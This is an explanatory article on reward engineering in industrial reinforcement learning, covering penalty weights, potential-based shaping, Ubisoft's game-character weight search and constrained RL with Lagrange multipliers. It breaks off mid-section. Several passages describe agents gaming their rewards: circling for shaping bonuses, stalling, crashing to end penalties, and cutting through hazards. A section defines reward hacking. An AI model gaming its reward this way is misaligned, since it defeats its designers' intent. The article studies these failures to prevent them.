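# Reward engineering in industrial reinforcement learning: combining rewards for success with penalties for undesired behaviour

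## How success rewards and per-step penalties are added into one number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a higher numerical score. The program, or *agent*, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated factory. At every time step it receives a description of its situation, picks an action and gets back a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each situation, and training changes that rule. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, which lasts until success, failure or a time limit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

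In *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024) call the work of choosing those numbers reward engineering. Their simplest example gives +10 for reaching a goal square on a grid and −1 for landing on any other square. Industrial reward functions usually have more terms, but most are still sums.

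Training maximises the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards in an episode. Designers usually shrink later rewards with a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the return of an episode lasting $T$ steps is

$$G = \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. (Many textbooks start the exponents at zero. That multiplies every return by the same constant and changes no comparison.) With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 that arrives at step 10 adds 0.599 to the return, and at step 20 only 0.358. Discounting therefore favours quick success. It also makes distant penalties cheap.

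### The composite reward

The most direct reward function gives 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, and until it does, every action looks equally good. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning (2022)* recounts an earlier argument that compares this goal reward with a penalty for every step taken before the goal. If the learner's estimates all start at zero, the number of steps it needs to find a good route can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward. Under the step penalty, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, because each action the agent has already tried looks slightly worse than one it has not. In a small test with two actions, left and right, and a discount of 0.95, the value gap between the better action and the worse one was about 0.0024 with the goal reward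 and 0.0485 with the step penalty, which makes the better action much easier to learn under the penalty.

So there are good reasons to give feedback at every step, even before the designer has any bad behaviour to discourage. In applied work there usually is some, and the reward takes this form:

$$R = R_{\text{terminal}} + R_{\text{shaping}} - \sum_k w_k \, \mathbf{1}[\text{behaviour } k \text{ occurs}]$$

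The *terminal reward* is given once, at the end of the episode, and defines the task. The *shaping reward* is there only to help the agent learn, for instance by adding a small amount for each metre of progress. The last part penalises undesired behaviours. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 on steps where behaviour $k$ occurs and 0 otherwise, and the *penalty weight* $w_k$ sets the size of the penalty for each such step. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of game characters at different weights. They write that the agent ignores the requirements if the weights are too low, and that the requirements distract it from the task if the weights are too high.

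Many penalties scale with an amount instead of switching on and off. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars that it could not observe, with eight terms in the reward:

| What the term measures | Weight | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the target (once) | +5.0 | terminal reward |
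| Distance to the target | −1 | shaping |
| Distance gained since the last step | +1.0 | shaping |
| Each time step | −0.05 | cost of time |
| Being inside a pillar | −0.2 | penalty |
| Closeness to a pillar, within 8 cm | −1.5 | penalty |
| Height above the pillar tops | −2.0 | penalty |
| Sudden change in the size of the movement | −0.03 | penalty |

The weights in such a table are hard to compare directly because some multiply a distance in metres, one multiplies a squared change, and others multiply a yes-or-no value. The height term is not necessarily ten times as strong as the collision term, even though its weight is ten times as large. A term's contribution depends on how large its quantity gets and how many steps it stays large, and both depend on the policy.

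### Pricing a hazard

A small example shows how the penalty weight affects an agent's behaviour. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. One route takes 10 steps and crosses a hazard on steps 4 to 7. Another takes 20 steps and avoids the hazard. Each step in the hazard subtracts $w$ from the reward.

The safe route has a return of $0.95^{20} = 0.358$. The short route earns $0.95^{10} = 0.599$ at the goal and pays $w$ four times, discounted, for a total charge of $(0.95^4 + 0.95^5 + 0.95^6 + 0.95^7)\,w = 3.02\,w$. The two are equal when

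$$w = \frac{0.599 - 0.358}{3.02} = 0.0795$$

The safe route is the better policy when the penalty is above roughly 0.08. Below that threshold, an agent that walks through the hazard has correctly solved the problem the designer posed, and a better learning algorithm would only find that solution faster. The threshold also depends on numbers that seem unrelated to hazards, such as the discount factor. If the designer raises it to 0.99, perhaps to help with longer tasks, the ten extra steps of the safe route reduce the discounted success reward by less, and the threshold falls to about 0.023.

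The safe route never touches the hazard, so it scores 0.358 however large the weight $w$ is. Choosing a large $w$ may still be a mistake, because the agent does not know the safe route at the start.

An agent early in training might reach the goal in 10% of attempts, at step 20, and spend the equivalent of 5 discounted steps per attempt in the hazard. Its average return is then $0.1 \times 0.358 - 5w$, while standing still away from the hazard returns 0. Standing still is better for this agent once the penalty weight $w$ exceeds $0.0358 / 5$, or about 0.007. The weight that makes the right policy optimal is eleven times this threshold. At $w = 0.08$, the agent's average return per attempt is $-0.36$.

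Increasing the reward for success does not close this gap. With a goal reward of 10, the two thresholds become about 0.8 and 0.07, still a factor of eleven apart. Improving the success rate alone does not close it either. With 5 discounted hazard steps per attempt and $w = 0.08$, even certain success at step 20 would bring a reward of 0.358 and a penalty of 0.40. The beginner has to learn to stay out of the hazard first. At a 10% success rate, trying beats standing still only once its exposure drops below about 0.45 discounted steps.

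A collapse is not certain, because most algorithms change the policy a little at a time, and a small change that takes the policy around the hazard also raises the return. But going around the hazard takes more skill than standing still, so the *do-nothing policy* is usually the easier improvement to find. *RLVP (2026)* reports an extreme case in which training used a penalty and no reward for the outcome, and task success fell to zero in every repetition of the training run (every random seed). This condition is harsher than a penalty weight that is merely too large, because doing nothing is optimal when there is no reward for the outcome.

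Some designers reward the agent for moving. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning (2025)* describes a reward for a small robot car that must get out of narrow dead ends: +500 for reaching the exit, −100 for a collision, −500 for a crash, and small per-step rewards for speed and turning, which discourage freezing. The terminal amounts are in the hundreds so that safety outweighs the combined shaping terms. However, rewarding motion can encourage the agent to prolong the episode, since it receives this reward only while the episode lasts.

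### Bonuses delay endings and penalties hasten them

Every per-step term also makes the total reward depend on how long the episode lasts. Without discounting, an agent that is penalised 0.1 per step with 200 steps left loses 20 by carrying on, so it does better to crash if that ends the episode with a penalty of only 10. If the per-step term is positive, the agent can gain by stalling. At +0.02 per step, it collects 2 by idling for 100 steps, which is twice the reward for a goal worth 1. It therefore does better to delay the goal, even if it then runs out of time to reach it.

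Discounting weakens the second effect but does not remove it. For a goal worth 1, delaying the finish by one step increases the discounted return when the per-step bonus exceeds $1 - \gamma$. A bonus of 0.02 is therefore safe at a discount factor of 0.95, where the threshold is 0.05, but rewards loitering at 0.99, where the threshold is 0.01.

The clearest evidence comes from imitation learning, where the reward is based on a classifier's score for how closely each step resembles an expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out that one common formula for this reward is always positive and another is always negative. In their three-state example, the expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A learner that steps back once before finishing is rewarded twice for the first move. At a discount of 0.99, the direct route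 has the higher return only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the last. The trained classifier would give rewards of about 0.3 for the first move and 0.48 for the last, so the loop has the higher return by a clear margin. With the negative formula, agents tend to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions (2020)* supports this with later experiments that compare the formulas on several navigation tasks. Agents with positive rewards learned none of the tasks and ran to the time limit in all of them. Negative rewards did well where finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task with several possible endings, they produced shorter episodes and fewer successes than a reward that could take either sign. A designer who tests on only one kind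 of task can easily miss the bias, because the agent appears skilled whenever the bias happens to favour the behaviour the task requires. *DERAIL (2020)* provides a pair of test environments for detecting the bias, identical except that every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other.

Hao's robot arm seems to have had the same problem. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy trained without the pillar-avoidance terms ended up colliding 100% of the time. Hao treats this as a failure to learn, and in the main experiments let the arm pass through the pillars with a penalty of 0.2 per step. The weights may explain the collisions. An arm that cannot yet reach the target receives a penalty of 0.05 per step for up to 100 steps, or up to 5 in total, plus a penalty for distance. If the preliminary runs used the same weights, hitting a pillar immediately added a penalty of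 only 0.2 and prevented any further penalties by ending the episode.

Sometimes the designer can calculate how large a terminal penalty must be. *Simulating, Fast and Slow (2024)* trains a policy to hit a target value with as few calls to a computationally demanding simulator as possible. Each call carries a penalty of 1, so with no other penalty a policy could get the highest possible total, 0, by never calling the simulator and never finishing the task. An episode that ends without reaching the target therefore receives a terminal penalty of $(L - l) + 1$, where $L$ is the budget of calls and $l$ is the number used. Together with the $l$ already deducted for calls, this brings the total for any failed episode to $-(L+1)$, one lower than a success that uses all $L$ calls. The calculation works because there is only one type of per-step penalty and its maximum total is known. With eight terms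 of the kind in Hao's table, the worst case is much harder to bound.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Shaping rewards can also go wrong, and an early case prompted the main theorem on the subject. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with numbers. Every step carries a penalty of 1, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then total 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely. If the step back also loses 3, the two steps total −2, the same as without shaping.

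Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general recipe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is high for promising states. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see what this does to the return, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

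$$\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_1) - \gamma\Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^3\Phi(s_2) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^{T+1}\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^T\Phi(s_{T-1})\big)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to $\gamma^{T+1}\Phi(s_T) - \gamma\Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\gamma\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so whichever policy was best before is still best.

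Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that breaking the condition on final states changes the solution the learner arrives at, and that a potential learned from data will not automatically satisfy this condition. The leftover term $\gamma^{T+1}\Phi(s_T)$ acts as a hidden terminal reward whose size depends on when and where the agent stops. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of shaping carries the guarantee.

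A potential can speed up learning. In one of the grid experiments in the 1999 paper, where a move succeeds 80% of the time, the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the step penalties still to come. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that a learner with such shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates already include the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate that later experience can correct.

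Klassen notes that potential-based shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. In the hazard example, it therefore doesn't change the difference in return between the beginner's attempts and standing still. The head start can help the agent get past the beginner stage sooner, but it doesn't remove that stage at $w = 0.08$.

If a designer writes the hazard penalty in potential form to get the guarantee for that too, the penalty cancels out once the agent leaves the hazard. Suppose every hazard state has a potential of $-c$ and every other state has a potential of 0. Entering the hazard on step 4 adds $-\gamma c$ to the reward, each further step inside adds $(1-\gamma)c$, and leaving on step 8 adds $c$. After discounting, these terms sum to zero, so the short route is as attractive as it was with no penalty.

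A behaviour penalty is generally meant to make the agent prefer a different policy from the one it would otherwise choose. Potential-based shaping is harmless because it cannot change which policy the agent prefers. Hao makes the same point about the closeness penalty in the arm's reward. The penalty takes the name "potential field" from robotics, but the arm incurs it on every step near a pillar and gets nothing back on leaving, so it changes the best policy by construction.

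In that case, Hao wanted the change. Hao trained the arm on pillars 3 cm in radius and then tested it on thicker ones. At 5.5 cm, policies trained with the full reward reached the target without a collision in 89.4% of attempts, against 9.5% for policies trained without the closeness and height terms. The safer paths were about 19% longer. Without those terms, raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 10 increased the success rate only to 18.0%. A collision penalty is zero whether the arm is one millimetre or five centimetres from the pillar, so a larger weight does little to encourage the arm to keep its distance. The choice of what to penalise mattered more here than the size of the weight, though Hao tested only a few values and a still larger one might have done better.

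### The reward is not the measure of success

Because the designer adds terms to the reward to steer training, the return cannot also be used to judge the trained policy. The designer judges the policy by a separate measure, the *task metric*. Hao's task metric was the share of attempts that reached the target without any collision. The plain success rate would have been misleading, because it stayed near 100% even for policies that passed through a pillar in 80% of episodes.

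Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explicitly separated the reward from the task metric. They simulated an animal on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The task metric was the animal's fitness, which rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions and measured the fitness each produced over a lifetime of learning.

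Rewards that only copied the fitness measure did not perform best, and every reward function that beat them all also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, measured as the difference in reward between being hungry and thirsty and being only hungry. Only a narrow range around that value helped, and larger penalties produced animals that drank often and ate too little. This is an example of the weight problem, although here the most useful penalty was on something the fitness measure ignored. The penalty was also tuned to one learning algorithm with a limited lifetime. Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward relative to the agent that will learn from it, so a different learner may need a different value.

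Once reward and metric are separate, an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. *Reward hacking* is earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Dharna and colleagues distinguish agents that game the training signal, satisfying the letter of the task, from agents that break constraints the designer thought the environment enforced. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gives the first formal definition. It compares a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with the true reward, and calls the proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the true one. This condition is extremely strict. If the agent may choose among all policies, including ones that act at random, the condition can hold only when one of the two reward functions is constant and so gives no basis for preferring one policy to another.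 Leaving terms out to keep the reward simple does not usually help.

By that standard, practically every useful reward function is hackable, so a designer cannot use the definition to judge whether a particular trained policy has gone wrong. *Correlated Proxies (2024)* offers a more practical test. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, on which the proxy and true rewards are correlated. A policy optimised for the proxy counts as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy.

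In the hazard example, an agent that crosses the hazard at $w = 0.05$ is reward hacking. It earns 0.448, compared with 0.358 for the safe route, because the designer set the penalty too low. An agent that stands still at $w = 0.08$ earns 0 when 0.358 was available, so the reward ranked the policies correctly but training never reached the good one.

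## A game character with three behaviour rules: searching for penalty weights at Ubisoft

Roy and colleagues wanted to know how hard it is to find good penalty weights by trial and error. The two lead authors did the work as interns at Ubisoft La Forge, a research group at the video game company. Their test case was training a computer-controlled character, a job that a game studio might have.

They describe the engineer's work as a loop with four stages. The engineer defines the desired behaviour, writes a reward function whose best policy shows that behaviour, trains an agent, and checks what the agent does. If the behaviour is wrong, the engineer changes the reward function and trains again. The engineer can't tell from a failed check alone whether the reward function is at fault, because deep reinforcement learning algorithms do not always find the best policy, and a correct reward function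 can still produce a bad character. In practice the engineer needs a reward function that leads the chosen algorithm to an acceptable policy, which a correct description of the task may not do.

### The Arena

The test environment, the Arena, is a simulated space with patches of lava, where the character has to reach a green tile. On the way it must look at a visible marker 90% of the time, stay out of the lava 99% of the time, and keep its energy above a minimum level 99% of the time. It can move, turn, jump and recharge. The reward is

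$$R' = R - w_{\text{marker}}\mathbf{1}[\text{not looking}] - w_{\text{lava}}\mathbf{1}[\text{in lava}] - w_{\text{energy}}\mathbf{1}[\text{low energy}]$$

where $R$ is 1 on reaching the goal, which ends the episode, plus a small shaping reward for getting closer.

This formula does not include the percentages. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) criticise fixed penalties in deep learning for this reason in *Position*. A penalty weight sets the rate at which training trades the requirement against the task, and so determines the level of compliance only indirectly. The engineer has to search for weights that produce 90%, 99% and 99%.

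Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one policy for every combination. Each run lasted 3 million steps, so the largest search used just over a billion steps in total. They then evaluated every policy on 1,000 episodes.

| Rules in force | Training runs | Runs that did well at the task and kept every rule |
|---|---|---|
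| Marker | 7 | many (weights from 0.1 to 2) |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

In the last search, no policy both followed the rules and had a success rate near 100%. An engineer could not have found this out by watching the characters play. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that projects often run hundreds of experiments in parallel, which makes it impractical to inspect each agent by hand. Here a program could check the agents, because each rule can be written as a yes-or-no test at every step.

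### Why the marker was easy and the lava hard

All seven marker weights produced characters that kept the marker rule. Moving and turning are separate actions, so the character can face the marker while walking in any direction. It senses lava through rays cast around it, so it can still detect lava while facing the marker. But avoiding lava can mean taking a longer route, and the lava rule allows contact with lava in only one step in a hundred.

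The same weight affects the two rules very differently. With the Arena's discount factor of 0.9, a character that breaks a rule on every step forever accumulates a discounted penalty of $w(0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 9w$. At the smallest weight on the grid, 0.1, this penalty is 0.9, which equals the highest discounted reward for the goal, earned by reaching it on the first step. Even the smallest weight therefore gave the character a strong reason not to ignore the marker for the whole episode.

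A short cut through lava incurs a much smaller penalty. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away by a route that crosses lava only at step 10, and 30 steps away by a route that avoids lava. These distances are invented, and the calculation ignores the shaping reward. Taking the detour reduces the discounted goal reward from 0.122 to 0.042, a loss of 0.079, while the step in lava carries a discounted penalty of $0.349w$. Crossing is therefore the better choice until $w$ exceeds about 0.23, and a character that crosses spends 5% of its time in lava, five times the limit.

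A weight of 0.23 also brings back the do-nothing problem, which the low discount factor worsens by shrinking the reward for a distant goal. If an agent early in training spends the discounted equivalent of one step per attempt in lava, its penalty is nearly twice the discounted reward for certain success at step 20.

### Two reasons for the failures

Roy and colleagues give two reasons why the search scales badly. The number of combinations of penalty weights grows exponentially with the number of rules, and the rules together narrow the set of acceptable policies. The results help to distinguish these two problems.

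If three of the seven values worked for each weight, whatever the other weights were, a three-rule grid would contain 27 good combinations out of 343. Running the full grid would take a lot of computation, but it would be unnecessary, because an engineer picking combinations at random would find a good one after about 13 tries on average. With five rules, the full grid would take 16,807 runs, and random picking about 69. Adding rules can therefore make an exhaustive search impractical even when good combinations are not especially rare.

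In the Arena, the number of good combinations fell from many to two to none as rules were added. A larger grid cannot cause that drop, so the rules must have interfered with one another or with learning the task, and a weight that worked in one combination failed in the next. The three-rule grid includes each of the two good pairs of marker and lava weights seven times, once with each energy weight, and none of these 14 runs succeeded.

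However, the three searches differ in more than the number of rules. The one-rule search used the marker, which hardly affects the task, and the second search added lava, which affects it a lot. There was no search with lava alone. Some of the drop from many successes to two may come from the difficulty of the lava rule, and would have appeared even if it had been the only penalty. The experiment shows that these three rules were hard to combine, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly the difficulty grows with each extra rule.

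### How much the empty grid proves

The grid was also coarse. Its seven values covered a hundredfold range, so neighbouring values differed by a little more than a factor of two on average, and the good region may be narrower than that. The good pairs were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0. Since 0.10 was the smallest value Roy and colleagues tried, the good region may also extend beyond the grid. If the pairs list the marker weight first, as the reward formula does, the lava weight was twenty times the marker weight in the first pair and four times in the second.

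A later experiment shows that useful weights can be far smaller. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a 10-by-10 grid with lava on a fifth of the tiles and a battery that ran down. Their paper, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, shares two authors with the Ubisoft study. They tried lava weights from 0 to 1, keeping all weights fixed within each run. Their algorithm runs several attempts from the same start and standardises the scores within the group by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. When they added the reward and penalties together before standardising, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum.

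This happens because the scores are divided by their standard deviation. If no attempt in a group reaches the goal and lava is the only active penalty, the scores differ only by multiples of the lava weight. The division cancels that weight, so 0.01 has the same effect as 1. When Girgis and colleagues standardised each term separately and applied the weights afterwards, lava visits changed gradually with the weight, and agents reached the goal more often. The range of weights worth searching depends on the algorithm as well as the task, so 0.01 does not apply to the Arena, where the Ubisoft team used a different algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic.

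Chance also matters, because each of the 343 combinations got only one training run. Results in reinforcement learning can vary a lot with the random seed, so a good setting with an unlucky seed would look bad. By contrast, Roy and colleagues averaged five seeds for each test of their own method, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to meet stated limits.

With that method they trained a character that reached the goal and followed five rules, including the three in the grid search, so acceptable policies do exist in the Arena. But those runs were also longer, at 10 million steps compared with 3 million for each run in the grid search, and some of the 343 characters might have succeeded with more time.

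### What a weighted sum can express

A finer grid and longer training would not help if no weights described the task correctly. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of such a task. An agent moves between three rooms. It must spend at least a third of its time in room 1, at least a third in room 2, and as much of the rest as possible in room 0. From room 0 it must move to room 1 or room 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to room 0. If the agent chooses between its two available moves with equal probability in every room, it spends a third of its time in each, which is the best it can do within the rules.

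If weights replace the rules, so that each step earns 1 in room 0, $\lambda_1$ in room 1 and $\lambda_2$ in room 2, no choice of weights singles out the right policy. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in room 0, which leaves too little time for the other rooms. If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy stays forever in the room with that weight. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same amount.

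Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also state a more encouraging result: under fairly mild conditions, there are always weights at which the best rule-keeping policy is among those with the highest return. However, policies that break the rules may tie with it. This happens when the best policy has to mix behaviours in exact proportions to use up its allowance.

This probably doesn't explain the empty grid. The Arena rules are upper limits on bad behaviour, and a designer would presumably be happy with a character that never touched lava. If the character can reach the goal with almost no violations, doing so earns more than standing still, which earns nothing, even when the penalties are heavy. In that case, the failures at high weights look more like failures of training than of the reward formula, though the published results are not enough to settle this.

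Fixed weights can work elsewhere. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) reports experiments with a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk without tilting too far. When trained on the main reward alone, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees and had an estimated 85% chance of violating the limits. With a fixed penalty, whose settings were chosen by grid search, it satisfied the limits throughout learning.

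### Cheaper ways to search

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search strategy would reduce the number of training runs. For a single weight, the engineer can use bisection, which starts with one value that is too low and one that is too high, then repeatedly halves the interval between them. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network that had to have at least half its parameters equal to zero. Bisection took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target, as many runs as the one-rule grid but with a more precise result. It works because the engineer knows after each run whether to raise or lower the weight. With three rules, a higher lava weight might fix the lava problem but stop the character from reaching the goal, and it is no longer clear which weight to change.

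Another option is to add the rules one at a time, keeping each weight that works before searching for the next. Three rules would need 21 runs. In the Arena this would probably have failed, because neither good pair of weights worked with any energy weight, but the engineer would have found this out 322 runs sooner.

An automated search can also stop bad runs early. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) used an optimiser that tries many settings for a ninth of the full training time, trains the promising ones for a third, and trains only the best of those in full. On a task where a simulated robot arm wipes dirt off a table, it tuned seven reward weights and seven learning settings, such as the discount factor, with as much computation as 80 full runs. A grid search with seven values for each reward weight would need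 823,543 runs, even without tuning the learning settings.

Tuning the weights and the learning settings together raised the median score on the wiping task from 101 with the default settings to 136, close to the maximum of 142. Tuning only the weights reached 108 and tuning only the learning settings reached 132, so most of the gain came from the learning settings. Tuning both was also best for a simulated humanoid learning to walk. With the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm, tuning the humanoid's weights alone helped more than tuning its learning settings alone, but with Proximal Policy Optimisation it helped less. Dierkes and colleagues also mapped one simple landing task in detail and found that the range of workable weights shifted with the learning settings and sometimes had abrupt limits. Roy and colleagues varied only the weights in their grid.

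This kind of search needs a score that distinguishes bad settings from slightly better ones. If the score is zero whenever a character breaks a rule or misses the goal, all 343 settings in the Arena tie at zero and the optimiser can't tell which are better. Partial credit would help, but the engineer would then have to decide how much each rule is worth, which is the original problem. Stopping a run early is also risky if a good setting looks bad at first, which may happen if the character learns to avoid lava before it learns to reach the goal.

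Sometimes a reward function has the wrong terms, and no search over weights will fix it. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes attempts to fix poor reward functions for a racing game by changing only their weights. This could improve performance, but it was not always enough.

Developers can also avoid a separate training run for every combination of weights by giving the weights to the policy as an extra input. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) did this for two large commercial games in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, building on earlier work by de Woillemont and colleagues in a small turn-based game. Training draws new weights at the start of each episode, and the user chooses among the resulting trade-offs afterwards. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they drew the weights for several driving styles independently. In the action game Horizon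 Forbidden West, which had 18 styles, independent draws performed poorly, partly because many styles were incompatible. They therefore mostly trained with one style active at a time, whereas the character in the Arena has to follow all three of its rules at once.

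## Stating limits and letting the algorithm set the weights

In the Arena, the engineer had to search for penalty weights that would produce the required percentages. In the method that Roy and colleagues propose, the engineer instead states the percentages, and an algorithm adjusts the weights during training until the agent's behaviour meets them.

The mathematical framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost function for each behaviour the designer wants to limit. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_k(\pi)$ is its expected cost for behaviour $k$, and $d_k$ is the limit on that cost, the task is

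$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_k(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

A policy that respects every limit is *feasible*. A policy must be feasible to count as a solution, however high its return, and it gains nothing by staying further below a limit. In a weighted sum, by contrast, enough extra reward can always make up for a violation, and every avoided violation raises the total.

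### How the multipliers move

Standard training algorithms maximise a single number, so the usual method combines the return and the constraints into one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_k(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that can't go below zero. Training adjusts the policy to increase $L$ and the multipliers to decrease it. If a policy exceeds a limit, the bracket for that limit is positive, so raising its multiplier can lower $L$ without bound. Only feasible policies keep $L$ high for every choice of multipliers.

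In practice the algorithm alternates between two updates. It holds the multipliers still and trains the agent for a while on the reward $R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$, where $C_k$ is the cost at each step. This is the same weighted sum as before. Then it measures the costs in recent experience and updates each multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_k - d_k)\big)$$

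Suppose the limit on time in lava is 1% and the step size is 10. If the agent spends 5% of its time in lava, the multiplier rises by 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 per update. If the agent improves to 3%, the multiplier rises by only 0.2. At 0.5%, the multiplier falls by 0.05, and the task reward counts for relatively more. The multiplier can settle where the agent's rate equals the limit, or at zero if the agent would stay within the limit without a penalty.

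Someone still has to choose the step size, and Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case where it is zero. They favour the multiplier because a badly chosen step size still solves the right problem, though slowly or poorly, while a badly chosen penalty weight solves a different problem. They tested this on a small classification task (not reinforcement learning) in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes. No penalty weight came within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the 20 step sizes did. At the target, accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalty weight. They acknowledge that a finer sweep might have found a good weight between 1 and 2.15. The multiplier made each training run take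 about 5% longer.

A multiplier that starts at zero also helps with the beginner's problem in the hazard example, where the safe route was the best policy only at weights above about 0.08, but an untrained agent did better to stand still at any weight above 0.007. With no penalty at first, the agent can learn the short route through the hazard, which returns $0.599 - 3.02\lambda$ and so stays positive until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.198. Between 0.08 and 0.198, the safe route is the best policy, and an agent that knows only the short route still does better to take it than to stand still. But if the multiplier passes 0.198 before the agent has found the safe route, the agent does better to stand still.

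In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the agent at first followed the demand for power closely and broke its safety limits. As the multipliers grew, it learned to respect the limits and followed demand when it could. It violated the limits less often than agents trained with fixed multipliers. Some engineers raise the penalties on a schedule instead, but then they have to guess the right final weight.

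### A target that no fixed weight singles out

Suppose training can produce two policies. Policy A returns 1 and breaks a rule on 10% of steps. Policy B returns 0.4 and never breaks it. The limit is 1%, and all episodes are the same length. An agent that uses A in a random tenth of episodes and B in the rest breaks the rule on exactly 1% of steps and returns

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46$$

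This is the best feasible combination of the two. If a fixed weight $w$ replaces the limit, policy A scores $1 - 0.1w$ and policy B scores 0.4, so A is better below $w = 6$ and B is better above it. At exactly 6 they tie, and so does every mixture of them, including mixtures that break the rule far too often, so no weight makes the mixture the designer wants the single best choice.

Roy and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but a constrained one may not.

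A multiplier deals with the tie by moving back and forth across 6. Below 6 the agent learns policy A, which is 9 percentage points over the limit. Above 6 it learns policy B, which is 1 point under. Each update under A therefore raises the multiplier nine times as much as an update under B lowers it, so the multiplier can hover around 6 only if the agent uses A about a tenth of the time. Averaged over training, this is the desired mixture, but the policy at the end of training may be either A or B. To get the mixture, the engineer has to save both policies and choose between them at random, or train a single policy that randomises. In this example the mixture gains only 0.06 over B, so an engineer might reasonably settle for B.

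A fixed penalty can also apply only to the excess over the limit. *CSPO* (2026) notes that with a smooth penalty, such as the squared excess, the solution generally matches the constrained one only as the penalty coefficient $\rho$ goes to infinity. In the two-policy example, the best mixture under a penalty of $\rho$ times the squared excess breaks the rule at a rate $3/\rho$ above the limit. With $\rho = 300$ the rate is 2%, twice the limit, and reducing it to 1.1% requires $\rho = 3{,}000$. According to *CSPO*, large coefficients can make the training signal noisier and the policy overly cautious.

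### Adapting the method to game characters

Most earlier work on constrained reinforcement learning focused on safety and dealt with one constraint at a time. A game character needs to follow several rules at once, so Roy and colleagues made three changes to the standard method.

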